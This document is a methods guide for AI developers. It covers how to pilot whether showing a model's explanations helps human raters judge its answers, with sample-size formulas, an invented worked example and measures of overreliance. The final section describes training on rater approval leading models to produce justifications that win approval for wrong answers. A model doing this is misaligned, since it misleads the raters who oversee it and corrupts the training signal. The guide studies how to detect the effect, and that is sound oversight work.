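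A compromise is to keep the items where the two verdicts agree and send the others to someone who can check them. Based on Kim and colleagues' results, if half of 1,000 answers were correct, explanations would turn about 55 rejections of correct answers and about 23 rejections of wrong ones into approvals. A specialist would then have about 78 answers to check instead of 1,000, and about seven in ten of them would be correct. This estimate assumes that nobody changes from approval to rejection, and it uses figures from people who saw each question only once. Raters who have just committed to a verdict may be slower to change it.

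The delay could fail because raters are reluctant to change their first verdict. H after the reasoning would then stay at its bare-answer level, even when the reasoning was good enough to justify a change. The delay could also fail because the first verdict has no lasting effect, so that F after the reasoning ends up as high as if raters had seen the reasoning from the start. Raters would then have to click twice as often, and the delay would protect only their first verdict from the reasoning's influence.

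## Running a pilot before fixing the display

Published experiments can suggest which displays are worth trying, but their H and F come from other people judging other models' answers. To get its own figures, a developer can run a pilot in which its raters judge answers whose correctness it already knows. Some raters see the candidate display and others see bare answers.

### The steps in order

1. Write down $q$, the share of correct answers among the questions raters will really get, and $k$, how many times worse a false approval is than a missed correct answer. A developer that picks $k$ after seeing the results can justify either display.
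2. Collect answers from the model that the raters will judge, on the kind of question they will get, and establish which answers are correct. An ordinary rater's verdict isn't reliable enough for this. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise answers, and these critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". Reference answers, thorough program tests or several experts without a time limit are better.
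3. Keep the mistakes that the model made on its own, with the justifications it wrote for them.
4. Assign raters to displays at random, and give one group bare answers. All groups should judge the same pool of answers during the same period. Each rater should stay with one display, because someone who has just read ten justifications may mark down a bare answer for lacking one.
5. Keep the time limit, pay, instructions and reference material of the real job.
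6. Record the verdict, the rater's confidence and the time spent on each answer.
7. Compute H and F for each display, and show the justification if $q\,\Delta H > k(1-q)\,\Delta F$.

The time raters spend on each answer is a rough indicator of whether they use the justification. If they spend no longer on an answer with a long justification than on one without any, they probably aren't checking the justification.

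Asking raters for their confidence is useful because a developer can adjust for leniency afterwards. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had people on a crowdsourcing platform classify images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. A fifth of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. When people saw the same share in the images that gave them feedback, labels pooled from nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other people gave probabilities, which the researchers adjusted using images with known answers. The resulting labels missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Such an adjustment can partly undo a display's effect on leniency, but it can't help if correct and wrong answers give raters the same impression.

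This works only if the pay scheme rewards raters for reporting their confidence honestly. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged raters from choosing 50%, and they warn against reading their raters' confidence as probabilities.

### How many judgements the pilot needs

F depends only on judgements of wrong answers, and these are usually the minority, so they determine the size of the pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $F_1$ to $F_2$, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each display needs

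$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[F_1(1-F_1)+F_2(1-F_2)]}{(F_2-F_1)^2}$$

judgements of wrong answers. For a rise from 50% to 60%, that is $7.85 \times 0.49 / 0.01$, or about 385.

This formula treats the judgements as independent, but some raters approve more readily than others, so ten verdicts from one person give less information than ten from different people. If each rater judges $m$ wrong answers and the correlation between one rater's verdicts is $\rho$, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten wrong answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and the pilot needs about 560 judgements per display, or 56 raters. The correlation is a guess until the developer has data, and at 0.10 the pilot would need about 730 judgements per display.

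Verdicts on the same answer also resemble one another, so it is much better to spread the 560 judgements over a hundred wrong answers, with five or six each, than over ten with 56 each. Kim and colleagues used a regression that allows for differences between participants and between questions, and this method suits a pilot too.

By this standard, many published experiments are small. Palod and colleagues had 100 judgements of wrong answers per display. An experiment of that size would miss a real rise from 50% to 60% about seven times in ten. The rise would have to be at least 19 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Wen and colleagues also had about 100 wrong outputs for each F, which was enough to detect the rises of 18 to 24 points that they found. Kim and colleagues calculated from pilot data that they needed at least 300 people. With 308 judgements per display,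 they could reliably detect a rise of about 11 points from a starting F of 50%. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 people on average, but many studies divide their participants among several displays.

The rating time depends on how often the model is wrong. If a quarter of its answers are wrong, raters must judge 1,680 correct answers to produce 560 judgements of wrong ones. At three minutes per judgement, that takes 112 hours per display and 224 hours for two, compared with about 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole human study. If only one answer in ten is wrong, two displays take 560 hours.

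A cheaper option is to include more of the model's wrong answers than raters would normally see and mix the pilot items into their normal work. H and F don't depend directly on the mix, and the developer can put the real $q$ into the rule. Epping and colleagues' platform similarly showed one image with a known answer for every two without. If half the pilot answers and a tenth of the ordinary answers are wrong, and raters see two ordinary answers for every pilot answer, about 23% of the answers they see will be wrong.

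### An invented pilot

This example and its counts are invented. A company is deciding whether to show raters its model's explanations. It expects 75% of the answers to be correct, and it has set $k$ at 3 because the ratings will train a reward model. It collects 300 correct and 100 wrong answers and assigns 56 raters to each display. Each rater judges 30 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, which takes about two hours.

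| Display | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 1,176 of 1,680 | 280 of 560 | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Explanation | 1,310 of 1,680 | 347 of 560 | 78% | 62% | 0.47 | −0.54 |

The explanations mainly made raters more lenient. In every 1,000 answers, they would add 60 approvals of correct answers, a gain of 60 units, and 30 approvals of wrong ones, a loss of 90. The company should therefore keep showing answers without explanations.

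That decision depends on $q$ and $k$. The next table gives the net gain from showing explanations, in units per 1,000 answers, if H and F stay the same.

| Share of answers that are correct | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | −140 | −439 |
| 75% | +30 | −30 | −179 |
| 90% | +60 | +36 | −24 |

The break-even value of $k$ is 0.67 when 50% of answers are correct, 2 when 75% are correct, and 6 when 90% are correct. A company whose model is right 90% of the time could therefore show the explanations at $k = 3$, provided that training on the ratings raised F by no more than another 12 points.

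The pilot is stronger evidence that F rose than that the company should show bare answers. Allowing for the correlation between one rater's verdicts, the 12-point rise in F is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so F almost certainly rose. The estimated net loss of 30 units is less certain, because it also depends on H and multiplies the uncertainty in F by $k$. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 90 units to a gain of about 30. The company's best estimate still favours bare answers, and training is more likely to raise F than to lower it.

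The company should also compare both displays with using no raters. At $q = 75\%$ and $k = 1$, approving everything unread costs 250 units per 1,000 answers, less than the 320 with explanations or the 350 with bare answers. At $k = 3$, approving everything costs 750, more than either display (600 with bare answers, 630 with explanations). This comparison matters most when the company uses the verdicts to filter answers. If it uses them to train a reward model, identical approvals would be useless.

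### Choosing a measure of reliance

A developer comparing its pilot with published results will find that "overreliance" has several meanings. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies in their review by three definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies use the traditional definition, which is based only on the final decision. Under that definition, overreliance is F and underreliance is $1-H$.

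Ten other studies use the "appropriateness" definition, which covers only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the AI's. Its two measures are relative AI reliance, which is how often people who were wrong at first switched to a correct AI answer, and relative self-reliance, which is how often people who were right at first kept their judgement when the AI was wrong. The last two studies use the "dominance" definition, which is based on whether the AI's influence on each decision was helpful or harmful.

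The choice makes a large difference to the figures. Suppose raters in the invented pilot judged each answer first without its explanation and then with it. Of 100 wrong answers, they approve 50 at first and another 12 afterwards. Of 300 correct answers, they approve 210 at first and another 24 afterwards. Nobody withdraws an approval. Relative AI reliance is then 24 out of 90, or 27%, and relative self-reliance is 38 out of 50, or 76%. The same verdicts give at least four different figures for overreliance, depending on how it is defined.

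| What counts as overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a wrong answer in the end (F) | 62 of 100 wrong answers | 62% |
| Giving up a correct rejection | 12 of 50 correct rejections | 24% |
| The same, as a share of all first verdicts against the model (the formula in Raees and Papangelis) | 12 of 140 first rejections | 9% |
| The same, as a share of all correct first verdicts (the count in Gor and colleagues) | 12 of 260 correct first verdicts | 5% |

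A developer collecting training data needs F, the only one of the four measures that counts all 62 approvals. The second measure is better for finding out whether an explanation leads raters to abandon correct verdicts, but it requires two verdicts on each answer. Twenty of the 22 reviewed studies collected judgements in two or more steps. Giving a first verdict may also change how raters read the explanation, so a two-verdict pilot can't replace a pilot of a display that collects only one.

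None of these measures works well for essays, plans or long programs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that such outputs can be partly right, and a person may accept a model's argument but not its recommendation. They propose measuring acceptance part by part, and judging open-ended advice by its outcome, which may take days or weeks to appear. In a pilot, experts could mark each claim or section in advance, and the developer could then calculate H and F over the parts. A verdict on the whole essay would still need its own definition of "correct", which the developer should write before the pilot starts.

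### Ways a pilot can mislead

Each of the following makes a pilot's results differ from those in the real job, usually in a predictable direction.

| Feature of the pilot | Likely effect on its results |
|---|---|
| Researchers planted the errors | F is too high if the errors are subtle and too low if they are crude |
| Half the answers are wrong, but fewer are in the real job | H and F are both too low |
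| Researchers chose questions that trick people | F for bare answers is too high, and justifications look better than they are |
| Satisfaction ratings replace correctness | Justifications look better than they are |
| Raters already know many of the answers | Justifications seem to have less effect, good or bad |
| Raters are new to the task | F is too high, and help looks more useful than it will be later |

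#### Planted errors

McAleese and colleagues used two sets of faulty code. In one, contractors had inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The other had natural bugs that a rater had already caught. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average. The AI critics also looked more useful on the inserted bugs, where contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, compared with 63% on natural bugs.

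The natural set isn't neutral either, because it contains only bugs that a person had found. A pilot also needs the natural errors that raters miss, so the developer has to establish which answers are correct without relying on raters. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of automatic detectors for false statements by language models, likewise warns that results on synthetic errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. For models that rarely make mistakes, it describes a compromise of keeping genuine errors but creating conditions that make them more likely. A developer could do this by asking harder questions of the same kind.

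#### The error rate

People miss rare things more often than common ones. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students knew what share of the cells they would see was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to make the same mistake. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

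Likewise, raters who seldom see wrong answers will probably approve more of everything, so a pilot in which half the answers are wrong would understate both H and F. This should matter most when raters know the error rate or learn it from feedback. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, showing people a balanced set of images with feedback made them report more cancerous cells, although these were no more common in the other images. A developer that regularly tests its raters on items with known answers should therefore use the same mix of test items in the pilot as in the real job.

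*Confirmation bias* (2025) used a realistic error rate instead of an artificial 50%. Its questions came from four fields in which GPT-3.5 was right about 75% of the time, and each person saw three of the model's correct answers and one wrong one. The drawback is that each person judged only one wrong answer.

#### Questions and raters

Kim and colleagues chose surprising questions, which left F little room to rise and H plenty. Gor and colleagues used questions designed to be hard for both people and AI, which may differ from ordinary work in a similar way. The safest choice is a random sample of the questions raters really handle, because those include easy ones.

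If the sample has a higher share of easy questions than the real job, many raters won't need the justification, and its effect will look too small. A developer can ask raters how familiar each question is, as Palod and colleagues did, and calculate H and F separately for raters who know the answer and those who don't.

Practice can change the results within a few sessions. When two AI teammates disagreed, the trivia teams in Gor and colleagues' tournaments picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% in later rounds. The topics also changed between rounds, so practice may not explain the whole gain. The teams played for points, and raters without feedback may improve less. Practised raters may also need less help from a display because they have learned to find the evidence themselves. A pilot should use experienced raters, or last long enough to compare raters' early and later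 judgements.

#### Satisfaction and confidence

Raters' preferences may not show which display leads to appropriate reliance, although collecting them requires no known answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people notice false statements by AI systems and concluded that neither satisfaction nor confidence can stand in for appropriate reliance. In one experiment they describe, people choosing a car were more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary search even when they made less accurate decisions.

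Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance. A pilot can record some of the checking directly, such as whether raters open a source or run a test. If F rises, these records help show whether raters stopped checking or checked and missed the error.

### Repeating the pilot after training

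Training on raters' approval changes the model's justifications, so the developer has to repeat the pilot with the trained model's outputs. The repeat should use the same questions and give raters outputs from before and after training in random order, without saying which is which. No rater should judge the same question twice. Wen and colleagues took the last two precautions.

The main warning sign is that approval rises while known correctness stays flat. This happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment, though missing text in the training data probably explains part of their result on the stories. Another warning sign, also seen in that experiment, is that raters grow more confident when they approve wrong answers. There is less reason to worry if approval and correctness rise together while F stays flat.

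Approval can rise only slightly even when F rises a lot. Suppose the invented company had set $k$ at 1.5, below the break-even value of 2, and so had adopted explanations. After training, 75% of the model's answers are still correct. With explanations, H rises from 78% to 79% and F from 62% to 78%, but overall approval rises only from 74% to about 79% because just a quarter of the answers are wrong. If 90% of the answers were correct, the 16-point rise in F would add only 1.6 points to approval. The more accurate the model is, the less a developer can rely on the approval rate to detect the problem.

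The company also shows the trained model's answers without explanations and finds an H of 71% and an F of 57%. Explanations now raise H by 8 points and F by 21, and the break-even value of $k$ has fallen from 2 to about 1.1. At $k = 1.5$, the company should stop showing explanations.

This second pilot can be smaller if it mainly needs to catch large changes. Detecting a rise in F from 62% to 78% takes about 125 independent judgements of wrong answers from each version of the model, or about 180 if each rater makes ten judgements and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is 0.05. A company close to its break-even value needs the full number, because a smaller rise could reverse its decision.

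F can also rise harmlessly, without the justifications becoming more persuasive. If training corrects the model's obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to spot. The developer should therefore report F on all wrong answers and also, as Wen and colleagues did, on the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues started with 250 questions per task and had only about 100 left, so the developer needs plenty of questions.
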